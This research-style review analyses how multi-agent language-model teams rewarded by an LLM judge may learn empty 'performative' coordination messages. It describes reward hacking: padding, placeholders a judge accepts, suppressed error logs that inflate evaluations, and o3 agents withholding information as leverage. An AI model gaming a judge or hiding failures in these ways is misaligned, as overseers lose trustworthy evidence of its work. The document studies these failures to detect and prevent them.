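# Performative coordination in multi-agent language-model systems rewarded by a judge

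## How a judge scores a team of agents, and what counts as an empty coordination message

Performative coordination occurs when language-model agents working as a team send messages that look like teamwork but neither change who does what nor give a partner information it uses. These messages are usually greetings, joint plans, acknowledgements or progress reports, although each of these can also be useful. Some developers have a second language model, the judge, read the record of a team's run and score it, and then train the agents on that score. If the judge gives credit for messages that only look like teamwork, training may reinforce them even though they don't advance the task.

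### A team of language-model agents

A language model on its own turns text into text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model's output may contain a tool call, such as a command to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's next input. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops and lets the agents pass text or files to one another. Often the agents are all copies of one model and differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far.

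Agents get their roles from their instructions. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), a set of test scenarios for agent teams, distinguishes planners, which allocate tasks, from actors, which carry them out with tools. One planner may direct all the actors, or the actors may write to each other directly. Anthropic describes a Research system in which a lead agent delegates to subagents working in parallel. Some teams have no leader. For one experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. A separate arbiter agent then ruled on whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

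Whether a message was needed depends less on the agents' roles than on what each agent can see. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a simulation framework for agent teams, gives each agent a public update on the shared state of the task and private facts such as its own remaining production capacity. A message that repeats the public update adds little because any agent can look that information up, but a partner learns private facts only if someone sends them.

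Agents on coding teams often work in private. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives two agents one feature each to add to the same code. Each agent works in its own container, an isolated copy of the workspace, and cannot see the other's edits. The agents can communicate only through a messaging tool, and a message appears in the recipient's prompt at its next step. The set-up does not force the agents to take turns, so a message can easily arrive after the edit it was meant to prevent.

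### From a judge's score to a reward

A judge is a language model that receives a transcript (the record of a run) and a rubric (a written list of criteria) and returns a score. Transcripts vary in content, and a judge can check only what its transcript includes. Zhu and colleagues use separate prompts for communication and planning, each scored from 1 to 5. The communication prompt contains the task, the agents' profiles and relationships, the results and the messages. The planning prompt contains the profiles and the planning text, but no separate record of results. Its rubric still includes whether the planning led to successful progress, which the judge can assess only from what the planning text reports. The team's coordination score is the average of the two scores. A run without any messages gets zero for communication, however well the agents worked.

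Other designs tie the judge's score more closely to what happened during the run. In *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which concerns agent teams for scientific research, a judge rates "Agent Collaboration" from 0 to 1 based on whether data flows correctly between agents and how well they handle errors. The judge must cite evidence from the execution trace, such as an error log. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its judge information that the agents lack about the correct way to solve the problem.

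A score changes the agents only when a developer feeds it back, not when it only ranks systems in a published table. There are two common ways to feed it back.

The simpler way is selection, in which a program produces several runs, prompts or team designs, keeps those with the best scores and builds on them without changing the underlying model. *Agent-GWO* (2026), a method for improving prompts, uses judge scores to break ties between equally accurate agents when a program can check the answers. Otherwise, it ranks agents by a weighted sum of judge scores. *Mimosa Framework* also uses a judge to guide changes to workflows, but separate scripts determine whether the team solved the task by comparing its outputs with reference results.

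Reinforcement learning goes further and alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the standard sequence: a strong model writes a rubric for each prompt, a judge applies the rubric to the trained model's responses, and the result serves as the reward. The arithmetic is simple. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the judge returns a 1 or a 0 for every criterion, each criterion carries a weight (negative for undesirable properties), and a formula combines the weighted answers into one number between 0 and 1. With positive weights only, a natural formula is

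reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all weights).

Suppose a rubric gives weight 3 to "every part of the task has a named owner" and weight 1 to "agents answer direct questions". A run that meets only the first criterion earns 3/4.

Both papers then train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm draws several responses to the same prompt, compares the reward of each with the average of the group, and makes the above-average responses more probable. Because only this comparison matters, a response that solves nothing can still become more probable if the judge scored the others in its group lower.

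Li, Ren and Yan (2026), in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, apply a judged reward to a whole team. Their judge, which they call a coach, scores every action of every agent from 0 to 10. It sees the agent's role, the input that the agent received, the action, and the output of any tools. If one agent fails because a file is missing, the coach can give the low score to the agent that should have produced the file. The reward for an action at step t is

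r_t = r_t^coach − 0.01 × D_KL,

where r_t^coach is the coach's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and D_KL measures how far the trained model has drifted from its starting point. Training also credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an early agent gains when later agents score well. In their data-science team the agents hand each other files rather than chat, and the coach grades the quality of actions in general, with no separate mark for coordination. The work therefore demonstrates that a judge's score can train a team. It has no direct bearing on what such a score does to conversation.

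An outcome reward is based on a check of the result, not on the conversation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives calculators and compilers as examples of such checks. Khatua and colleagues use one for evaluation. A program merges the two agents' changes, with a small model to resolve trivial conflicts, and runs the tests for both features. If the changes do not merge, both agents fail. If that result were used as a reward, it would be the same whether the agents had exchanged fifty messages or none.

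Ignoring the messages is also the weakness of an outcome reward. A team that talks well and fails gets no reward, but a team that succeeds gets the full reward even if its messages contributed nothing. *Beyond Task Success* addresses this problem in a cooperative cooking game by adding kitchens in which either agent could complete the order alone. A finished order in one of these kitchens is weak evidence that the two agents coordinated.

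### Two tests for an empty message

A message counts as performative coordination if it looks like teamwork and fails two tests.

- Did it change who does what? A message passes if it leads to a division of labour that the agents' later actions follow. A plan that both agents endorse and neither follows does not pass, and neither does a plan that repeats the assignment they already had.
- Did it give the partner something it used? The content must be new to the receiver, must bear on what the receiver does next, and must enter into that action.

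A message is not empty if it passes any one of the tests, and a long message passes if any part of it does. Whether a question is empty depends on the answer it gets.

The second test is harder to apply because an agent can receive a fact without using it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this with puzzles split between two agents, so that neither half is enough to find the answer. They code each conversation for whether its claims trace back to a stated source, whether an agent asked its partner for a specific fact, whether a message combined facts from both halves before the decisive claim, and whether the receiver recomputed the answer before accepting it. An agent can recite its whole half of the puzzle and still have no effect if its partner never combines the two halves.

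"Used" can be read in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the message's content must appear in the partner's later work. In the stronger sense, the partner would have acted differently without the message, which an experimenter can test only by deleting or blocking it and rerunning the task. Most records of agent teams support only the weaker reading. Chen and colleagues come closer to the stronger one in a group-decision task, where they measure the share of agents whose final vote differs from their first. This measure is useful but rough, because an agent may change its vote merely to join the majority, and an agent that keeps its vote may have learned something that confirmed it.

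Neither test depends on whether the message is true or how long it is. "My tests pass" can be accurate but empty because it makes no difference to anybody, while a false claim that nobody is working on a certain function can redirect a partner's edits and so not be empty. A 600-word message that contains the one default value a partner needs also passes, though it is wasteful.

Zhu and colleagues give an example of bad communication in which two agents are building a structure in the game Minecraft. One cannot get smooth sandstone and asks for help, and the other replies that there is some in a chest near the crafting area. That reply passes the tests if the first agent then goes to the chest. The next four messages propose going to the chest, three of them in almost identical words, and add only an offer to come along. The tests apply to each message separately because a conversation can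 be useful, as this one was, even when most of its messages are not.

The definition also doesn't require intent. "Performative" here describes only what a message did in its run, though the word can suggest a show put on for an audience. An acknowledgement that fails both tests is empty whether the model produced it out of habit, because its instructions required one, or because training rewarded it.

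### Two transcripts of one task

This constructed example is modeled on a failure that Khatua and colleagues record in real coding agents. Agents A and B each add a feature to the function `save_table`, on lines 40 to 60 of `export.py`. A adds a choice of text encoding and B adds compression. Each feature needs a new parameter in the function's signature on line 40. Each agent knows the other is working on the same function, but neither can see the other's edits.

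Transcript P has six messages and transcript Q has two.

| Message | Changes who does what? | Gives the partner something it uses? |
|---|---|---|
| P1: A greets B and offers to cooperate closely on `export.py` | No | No; B's instructions already name the file |
| P2: B proposes a joint plan in which each builds its own feature and both avoid conflicts | No; this was the assignment | No |
| P3: A accepts the plan and calls it clear | No | No |
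| P4: B reports good progress | No | No |
| P5: A reports that it has added `encoding` on line 40 | No; B keeps its own edit of line 40 | No; the fact is new and relevant, but B does not act on it |
| P6: B thanks A and reports that its feature is complete | No | No |
| Q1: A will edit lines 40–46, including the signature, and add B's parameter there; it asks B to keep to lines 52–60 | Yes; only A edits the signature | Yes; B leaves lines 40–46 alone |
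| Q2: B agrees and asks for `compress=None`, because its code reads `None` as "decide from the file name" | Partly; it settles the split that A proposed | Yes; A enters `None` on line 40 |

In P, both agents rewrite lines 40 to 46, which causes a merge conflict. In Q, the changes merge, and we assume they pass both sets of tests. No message in P is false, since each feature works on its own branch and the progress reports are accurate.

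P5 would have passed both tests with the same wording if it had arrived before B edited line 40 and B had then moved its edit elsewhere. Whether a message is empty therefore depends on what happens in the run, not on the wording alone. A judge can distinguish P5 from a timely warning only if it receives B's edits along with the messages and checks them.

The two acceptances, P3 and Q2, differ in a similar way. In Q2, B's agreement settles who edits the signature, which was undecided until then. In P3, the agent agrees to something the instructions had already settled. So the fact that a message is an acknowledgement doesn't show that it is empty.

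An outcome reward gives run P 0 and run Q 1. A judged reward depends on the rubric and on what the judge is shown, and a judge might well score P higher, if only for its visible planning and courtesy. Suppose it gives P 0.8 and Q 0.6. If these were the only two runs in a GRPO group, the average would be 0.7, and the update would make P's messages more probable and Q's less probable, the opposite of what the outcome reward would do.

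### Three claims to keep apart

That last step rests on invented scores, and the argument that judged rewards produce performative coordination contains three claims that need different evidence.

Empty messages occur in agent teams. To show this, a researcher has to compare messages with the actions that follow them, but doesn't need a judge or a training run.

Evidence that judges score empty messages highly has to come from the scores, ideally from comparing the scores of transcripts that have different messages but the same work and result.

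Training on judge scores makes empty messages more common. Supporting this claim requires counting empty messages before and after training, both in a team trained on judge scores and in one trained on a different reward, since the number of messages can increase for other reasons.

None of these claims implies the next. A team may send mostly acknowledgements even if no judge has ever scored it, and a judge that gives higher scores to acknowledgements may have little effect on training if most of the reward comes from tests.

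## The case that judged rewards produce the messages

The argument that judged rewards cause performative coordination combines the three claims. Agents initially send some empty messages, for whatever reason. The judge gives a slightly higher score to a transcript with more visible teamwork than to one with equally good work but less visible teamwork. Training makes higher-scoring runs, and the messages in them, more likely. After enough rounds, the agents send more greetings, plans and acknowledgements but complete no more tasks.

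### Why a judge would pay for an empty message

A judge that receives the messages but not the workspace cannot distinguish a true report that the tests pass from a false one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for human evaluators who see only part of what happened, but its reasoning depends only on the gap between events and observations. The evaluator forms a belief about the unseen part and scores the run by its expected value under that belief. Training on these scores maximises how good the runs look to the evaluator, which may differ from how good they are.

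Lang and colleagues study cases where the same events always produce the same observations. They prove that if no behaviour both looks best and is best, the best-looking behaviour must have at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the evaluator overestimates the agent by more than it would have overestimated the best behaviour. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the agent by less than it would have underestimated the best behaviour, but the agent performs worse because it spends effort proving what it did.

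Their examples use an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The agent learns to suppress error messages if the evaluator trusts a silent log too much, and to print a needlessly long log if the evaluator distrusts silence too much. Similarly, a team's progress reports can hide that nothing works, and a team that works well can waste turns narrating its work. The scoring scheme of Zhu and colleagues leans towards distrust of silence. It gives a run without messages zero for communication, so even a team with nothing to discuss has a reason to talk.

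The judge of a team is probably in a worse position than the evaluator in this model. Lang and colleagues leave out systems that tell the evaluator how their own work went, but nearly all the evidence in a transcript of messages consists of such reports.

Full access to the workspace would still leave a harder problem, because no transcript records what the partner would have done without the message. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods for agent teams, makes this point about a lead agent's decision to start a subagent. The value of the decision is

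E[R | history so far, start] − E[R | history so far, do not start],

where R is the team's reward and E its expected value. Records of past runs cannot supply this difference unless they contain both choices after the same history, or unless the researcher adds assumptions. A plain comparison of runs with and without the subagent mixes different histories. The same reasoning applies to messages. Agents may write more when a task is going badly, for example, and then even useful messages would tend to accompany failure.

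A judge that reads one transcript once has to guess how much credit each part deserves. Knowing that the team succeeded doesn't help much, because successful teams may also send redundant or irrelevant messages, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out. One way around this is to run the task again. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which a judge only selects a promising stretch of a run, and fresh continuations from that point determine how much credit the stretch gets.

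Rubrics tend to replace this guess with something a judge can see. A judge can check by reading whether "each agent shares a plan", but not whether the plan changed what anyone did. An empty plan meets the criterion, so the judge is correct to give it credit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates this problem from judge error. If a rubric doesn't list precision, relevance or concision, a model's answers can get worse in those respects while satisfying the listed criteria, and a stronger judge would apply the same incomplete rubric more faithfully.

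Judges may also prefer these messages without any rubric, because they learned from human writing, in which people who agree on plans and confirm receipt often work well together. Messages take people time to write, so people usually send them for a reason. An agent can produce an acknowledgement almost instantly, which makes it weaker evidence of the work behind it. This is a conjecture about what judges have learned, but such an association would matter in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave known biases to a judge of single-model answers. Training tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature accompanied good answers early on.

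### How training enlarges a small preference

GRPO's comparison within a group gives each run an advantage, a number that sets how strongly an update raises or lowers the run's probability. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a work on mathematical reasoning. As *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, explains, it does without the separate model that older methods train to predict rewards, and takes its baseline from the group instead:

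advantage of a run = (its score − the group's mean score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify a small preference. Suppose a team attempts one task eight times. Four runs contain cooperative wording that changes nothing, and a judge scoring from 0 to 10 gives those runs one extra point. If all eight runs fail, the cooperative runs score 6 and the plain runs score 5. The mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each cooperative run gets an advantage of +1 and each plain run gets −1, a gap of 2.

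Now suppose that success adds 4 points and that half the runs of each kind succeed. The standard deviation rises to about 2.06 because most of the variation in scores now comes from the outcome. The wording still adds one point, but the average gap it causes falls to 1/2.06, or about 0.49.

| | All eight fail | Half of each kind succeed | All eight succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with cooperative wording | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 6, 6 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
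| Scores without it | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 5, 5 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 2.06 | 0.5 |
| Average gap due to wording | 2 | 0.49 | 2 |

Training therefore pushes hardest on the wording when every run fails or every run succeeds. When every run succeeds, the messages at least accompany finished work. When the task is too hard for the team, wording is the only thing in this group that training can learn from. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where a single mathematics model trained against judges with known flaws exploited those flaws only on hard problems.

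The size of the preference hardly matters when nothing else separates the runs. If the judge added only a tenth of a point for the wording, the failed runs would score 5.1 and 5, the standard deviation would fall to 0.05, and the advantages would again be +1 and −1. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version of the formula with a minimum standard deviation, but this helps only if the minimum is larger than the spread that the preference produces. If the software divided the sum of squared differences by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation, the advantages would be about ±0.94.

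Training can favour empty messages even when they do some harm. Suppose the cooperative wording distracts the agents, so that only one of the four cooperative runs succeeds, compared with two of the four plain runs. The cooperative runs score 10, 6, 6 and 6, and the plain runs score 9, 9, 5 and 5, so both kinds average 7. Because the wording adds one point and success adds four, training favours the wording as long as it lowers the success rate by less than 25 percentage points.

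These figures assume that the judge can distinguish success from failure. If it is given only the messages, and failed runs end with reports as confident as successful runs do, the 4 points for success disappear from the scores. The gap then stays at 2 even when half the runs succeed.

Other algorithms weaken the effect without removing it. Without the division by the standard deviation, the gap would be one point in every column, including those for hard tasks. Li and colleagues, who trained three-agent teams on scores from a coach, normalise over a whole batch of tasks. If a batch consisted of the sixteen runs in the first two columns, its standard deviation would be about 1.80 and the wording would produce a gap of about 0.55 on both tasks. Li and colleagues chose to normalise over the batch because agents late in a pipeline receive a different prompt in each run. The eight-run example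 avoids that difficulty by giving each run a single score.

### What the argument needs

The judge's preference has to be consistent for its effect to build up. In the example, every cooperative run gets one extra point, but real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to wording or success. If this noise has a standard deviation of one point, a one-point preference produces a gap of roughly 0.9 among failed runs instead of 2, and a preference of a tenth of a point produces a gap of about 0.1. The effect of a small preference can still build up over thousands of groups because the noise averages out. It would not build up if the judge rewarded an acknowledgement on one task and marked it down as padding on the next, unless the agents learned to tell the two kinds of task apart.

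The agents must also produce such messages already, because training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in its samples. Lyu and colleagues define a flaw's exposure as the rate at which the model produces the exploiting answer multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. The model produced the answers they studied, such as a lone bracket, so rarely that they had to add those answers to its earlier training before any exploitation occurred. Empty coordination messages are unlikely to be that rare, since agents instructed to collaborate ordinarily send acknowledgements and restate plans.

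The same comparison also limits the growth. Once all eight runs contain a joint plan, having one no longer raises a run's score above the group's average, so the incentive to add more disappears. It continues only if the judge gives higher scores for longer plans or more frequent updates. A rubric that checks whether the agents shared a plan should therefore produce one superfluous plan per run, while a rubric that grades how well they communicated could produce much more superfluous communication.

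Finally, sending messages must take little away from the work. A message uses tokens and may take up a turn, so when either is tightly limited, talking can leave the task unfinished. Li and colleagues cut off each output from their mathematics teams at 4,000 tokens. In the team built on the larger of their two base models, all three agents' responses became shorter during training while the share of code-running actions rose, so a judged reward doesn't always make agents wordier. But the coach that judged them also saw the results of the code and, for the last action, the correct answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the token limit from that of a better-informed judge.

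The weight of the reward also matters. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) trained a single model to split its reasoning into parallel branches and gave it a bonus for the time saved. There was no clear sign that the model opened pointless branches to earn the bonus. The bonus was small and capped, so correctness dominated the reward, and each attempt was limited to 40,000 tokens. If the argument is right, a coordination score that counts for as little beside the test results should produce few extra messages.

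### Who has made the argument for agent teams

The closest published statement of this case is in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey that lists "communication padding" among five kinds of reward hacking specific to agent teams. When a judge or a trained scoring model grades messages, agents write longer ones to collect partial credit. The survey's table of risks lists "over-communication" for judge-scored messages and "step-padding" for rewards given for individual steps. For a shared outcome reward, it lists a different risk, that some agents leave the work to others.

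The survey also argues that each added reward gives agents another score to exploit. A reward that combines task performance with scores for individual steps, tool use and a judge's opinion gives them four, and only task performance is measured by checking the result. In the papers the survey reviews, methods with many added rewards tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few. The survey offers hacking as one possible explanation, but only as a hypothesis, because the papers' results are not directly comparable.

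For communication padding, the survey refers to debate-style systems and names one work, *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026). That work trains a single model, not a team, to propose research ideas. A panel of three other agents acts as the judge, discussing each idea and deciding whether it matches the idea in a published paper. Training never changes the agents on the panel. While developing the judge, Salimi and colleagues saw the model produce ideas that were too long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. In one case, the model wrote a placeholder instead of an idea, and the judge, which had the published abstract, supplied the missing idea in its own reasoning and then rewarded the match.

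This is good evidence that a model can learn to earn a judge's reward with text that has little or no content. It is weaker evidence about messages between agents, because the model was asked only for ideas, and an empty idea fails that task. An empty message may accompany good work, and a judge then has less reason to object to it.

Li and colleagues did train a team on scores from a judge, the coach, and their results may show a different kind of exploitation. On data-science tasks, the coach gave higher scores to regression problems, in which the team predicts a number, than to classification problems, in which it predicts a category. Success on classification rose from 43.8% to 56.2% and then fell back to 43.8%, while success on regression rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this preference.

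The evidence for that suspicion is weak. It comes from one training run, with 24 evaluation attempts at each checkpoint, and the fall in classification is two attempts out of sixteen. Regression work may also have scored higher because it was better, and the agents did not choose which kind of problem they received. A judge's preference for one kind of problem can influence training here because scores from different tasks are normalised together. Comparing scores only within groups of runs on the same task would remove that influence, but it would not remove the influence of a preference for cooperative wording, since runs of the same task can differ in wording.

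None of these works compares the number of empty messages before and after training on a judge's scores. For agent teams, the case is therefore an inference from reward hacking in single models, supported by an explanation of why judges would be vulnerable.

### What the view predicts

If the argument is right, training should raise the judge's scores while the team's results stay flat. Wang and colleagues write a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and define reward hacking as a period in which the average bias rises while average quality stays level or falls. For a team, quality would be measured by checking the outcome of the task. Scores and results may well rise together early in training, when the agents still have real mistakes to correct. On this argument, the two should then diverge, and this should happen sooner on tasks that the team almost never solves.

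*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows how a researcher could watch for the separation. Every 20 training steps, its protocol has the current model answer a set of test prompts unlike those used in training. Both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. The warning signs are a widening gap between their scores and a growing share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met. This may not be enough for coordination, because a stronger judge that reads the same messages may also favor visible teamwork. The gap would then stay small even as the empty messages multiplied.

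Message ablation, which deletes or blocks messages to see whether the results change, doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. If this view is right, its effect should stay about the same during training. Suppose a team solves 40% of its tasks before training, and 38% when its messages are blocked. After training, it sends twice as many messages and solves 41%, or 39% when they are blocked. The added messages contributed nothing, because blocking all messages still lowers the success rate by only two points. If the team had learned to coordinate, blocking its messages should lower the rate more after training than before. A real experiment would need many runs to detect differences of this size.

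Longer messages alone would not confirm that judged rewards produce empty messages. Salimi and colleagues point out that the standard form of Group Relative Policy Optimization can favour long outputs whatever the judge prefers, and they use a variant meant to correct for this. A comparison of judge scores with outcome rewards must therefore use the same algorithm for both. If judged rewards are the cause, empty messages should increase more under judge scores, and the difference should shrink when the judge can see the workspace or when the rubric gives no credit for plans and updates that no partner used.

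## The case that the messages have other causes or do useful work

A team of agents could fill its transcript with greetings and progress reports even if no judge had ever rewarded such messages. The agents may lack the skill to coordinate, or the system may give them too few means of doing so. Many of the messages may in fact be useful in ways that an outside reader misses. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same team, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer changes the reward.

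### Agents that cannot tell what a partner needs

To write a useful message, an agent has to work out what its partner is about to do, which fact would change that, and whether the partner already has it. On the missing-skill view, agents do this badly but can still write what a cooperative colleague would typically write, so they produce plans and updates that would suit almost any partner.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail to track common ground, the knowledge that partners believe they share. In their experiment, a director described 12 pictures of baskets one at a time, and a matcher had to pick them out from a set of 16 and put them in the same order. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to settle on descriptions. Each pair played four rounds with the same baskets.

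The 32 human pairs gained an average of 4.0 percentage points in accuracy per round, and their dialogues became about 75 words shorter each round. Once both partners know which basket a phrase refers to, they can drop the rest of the description. The 18 pairs of two GPT-5.2 copies lost 5.3 points per round, and their dialogues didn't become significantly shorter. Pairs in which a model directed a human lost the most accuracy, 15.3 points per round.

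The models in this experiment kept talking while understanding each other less, as the missing-skill view would predict. But their messages were failed attempts to pass on information, not pleasantries, and some of the errors may have come from misreading the pictures. Zeng and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning to keep its replies fast. The deficit may not be general. Zeng and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which pairs of models improved over 50 rounds, with both partners learning after each choice whether it was right. Khatua and colleagues found that coding agents divided the roles successfully in some runs.

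An older study complicates this view. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) had a model write one side's replies in recorded conversations between people, each from the same history the person had seen. They counted replies that asked for clarification, asked a follow-up question or only acknowledged what the other person had said. GPT-3.5's replies were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to do any of these. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a study of assistants with long-term memory, still cites this group's finding that models presume common ground instead of building it.

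That finding supports the claim that a skill is missing, but it doesn't explain a surplus of acknowledgements, because GPT-3.5 produced too few. Instructions may account for the difference. When Shaikh and colleagues told the model to ask questions and show empathy, the share of its replies that asked a follow-up question rose from 10.8% to 42.3% in emotional-support conversations. The share for people was 27.9%. The model still often asked questions at points where a person would not have. A prompt that tells agents to collaborate could likewise produce more coordination talk without improving its timing.

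### Systems that leave agents nothing to coordinate with

The system-design view attributes the messages to the agents' working conditions. If no list records who owns which part of a task, an agent can only announce what it is doing and hope that its partner notices. If there is no protocol for handing over results, a progress report is a reasonable guess at what others want. A more skilled model might write better announcements, but a shared task list would make many of them unnecessary. MAST, a taxonomy of failures in agent teams, gives some support to both views because it traces many failures to system design and others to agents' weak grasp of what their partners know.

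Moltbook, a social platform on which language-model agents post and comment, is an extreme case of missing structure. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, analysed 800,730 posts and 3,530,443 comments from three weeks in January and February 2026. To find out whether comments responded to their posts, they first removed common words such as "the" and measured the overlap between the words that remained:

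J(comment, post) = number of distinct words in both / number of distinct words in either.

They then subtracted the overlap that the comment would have with any post:

specificity = J(comment, its own post) − average J(comment, ten random posts).

Suppose a post on database backups has 20 such words and a comment has 8, of which 4 also appear in the post. Together the two texts contain 24 different words, so J is 4/24, or about 0.17. If the comment's average overlap with ten random posts is 0.01, its specificity is about 0.16. A comment containing only praise for the post and a request for followers will usually score zero, but it can score below zero if the random posts also contain requests for followers.

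Shekkizhar and Earle applied the measure to about 50,000 pairs of posts and comments. They report that 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with their post, and that 56% shared no content words at all. The 65% presumably also includes comments whose overlap with the post was no greater than chance.

Word overlap misses comments that discuss the same subject as the post in different words, so Shekkizhar and Earle also compared the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. By this measure, 29% of the comments with no shared words were meaningfully related to their post. That leaves roughly 40% of the whole sample generic by both measures.

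Later comments also added less. On average, 82% of the words in the second comment on a post were new to the thread, compared with 32% in the fifteenth and 10% in the thirtieth. Some decline is inevitable because later comments reuse common words, and the study has no human threads for comparison. The figures for late comments also come only from unusually long threads, and the median post had four comments.

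Only 5% of comments replied to another comment, but these replies were more closely related to what they answered. Of the replies, 27% shared no content words with the parent comment, while 56% of comments made directly on posts shared none with the post. This is the study's best evidence for the design view, because agents seem to respond more relevantly when the format gives them a particular message to answer. However, Shekkizhar and Earle acknowledge that the agents that use replies may simply be better.

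Their own explanation combines the two views. Models trained to take turns in a dialogue may default to plausible standalone messages when they post to a public feed, and Moltbook gives them no shared task, no structured turn-taking and no feedback except upvotes. Upvotes probably didn't shape these comments much, even though they are a kind of reward. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a separate study of the platform, found that agents hardly adapted their posts to community feedback or to the agents they interacted with.

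Moltbook shows that agents can produce a great deal of generic text without a coordination judge, but it doesn't show why agents on a team do so. Its agents had no common task to divide. Outsiders don't know which models or prompts the agents ran on, and some owners may have asked for self-promotion. The specificity measure also can't distinguish an empty comment from a useful short one. "Yes, since Tuesday" may score zero even if it answers the post's question.

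Shekkizhar and Earle also used a judge to sort comments into categories. They gave it 2,000 pairs, of which 500 had high specificity, 1,000 had zero and 500 had negative specificity. The judge labelled 28.0% of them spam and 8.2% generic affirmation, the category closest to an empty acknowledgement. Because the researchers fixed the size of each group in advance, these percentages are not rates for the platform. The negative group had the most spam, at 42.6%, and made up a quarter of the sample regardless of its share of Moltbook. On a subset of 200 pairs, a second judge chose the same category only 66.5% of the time.

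### Agents that withhold help when it is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave agents much of the structure that Moltbook lacks. Ten copies of one model played 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two open tasks, and each task required four particular pieces. A public directory listed which agent held each piece. On its turn, an agent could request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as it liked. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy.

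The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. An agent's own revenue came only from the tasks it submitted, so sending a piece neither helped nor hurt the sender. An agent's best policy was therefore to ask every holder for the pieces it needed, send whatever others requested, and submit each task as soon as it was complete. A program that followed this policy finished 204 tasks on average, which Yadav and colleagues used as the ceiling.

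To test whether agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the system asked the listed holders for every missing piece in each round, so a team that still failed was presumably not sending pieces. With automatic replies, every request received a truthful answer, so a team that still failed was bad at asking or submitting. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling, and the last column counts requests and transfers in normal play.

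| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies | Messages per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 10.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 5.0 |
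| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 24.0 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness to share information. It performed close to the maximum when the system sent the information for it, but did badly when it had to send the information itself. A search of what the agents wrote privately before acting found language about withholding or leverage in 39.3% of o3's entries and in none from Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information a bargaining chip. When Yadav and colleagues gave senders a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they shared, o3's output rose from 34 tasks to 100. Gemini-2.5-Flash, by contrast, answered well when requests arrived automatically, but finished only about a quarter of the possible tasks when it had to make the requests itself.

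Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In normal play it answered 94.6% of requests, and only 0.1% of its private entries contained language about withholding or leverage. Automatic requests cut its output to about a third of the normal level and the share of ready tasks it submitted from 95.4% to 60.7%. The drop in output is hard to explain if the problem was a refusal to share. Perhaps o3-mini couldn't handle so many requests. GPT-5-mini shows a similar pattern, answering a larger share of requests under automation but submitting fewer of its ready tasks. For both models, the condition may not separate unwillingness from trouble handling many messages.

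The results count against a simple version of either view. An agent that receives a request doesn't need to infer what its partner wants, so an inability to model its partner doesn't explain o3's failure to send. The directory and the clear tasks didn't produce good teamwork on their own, but some further structure helped. Adding the three rules of the best policy to the prompt roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78%, though both stayed below the ceiling.

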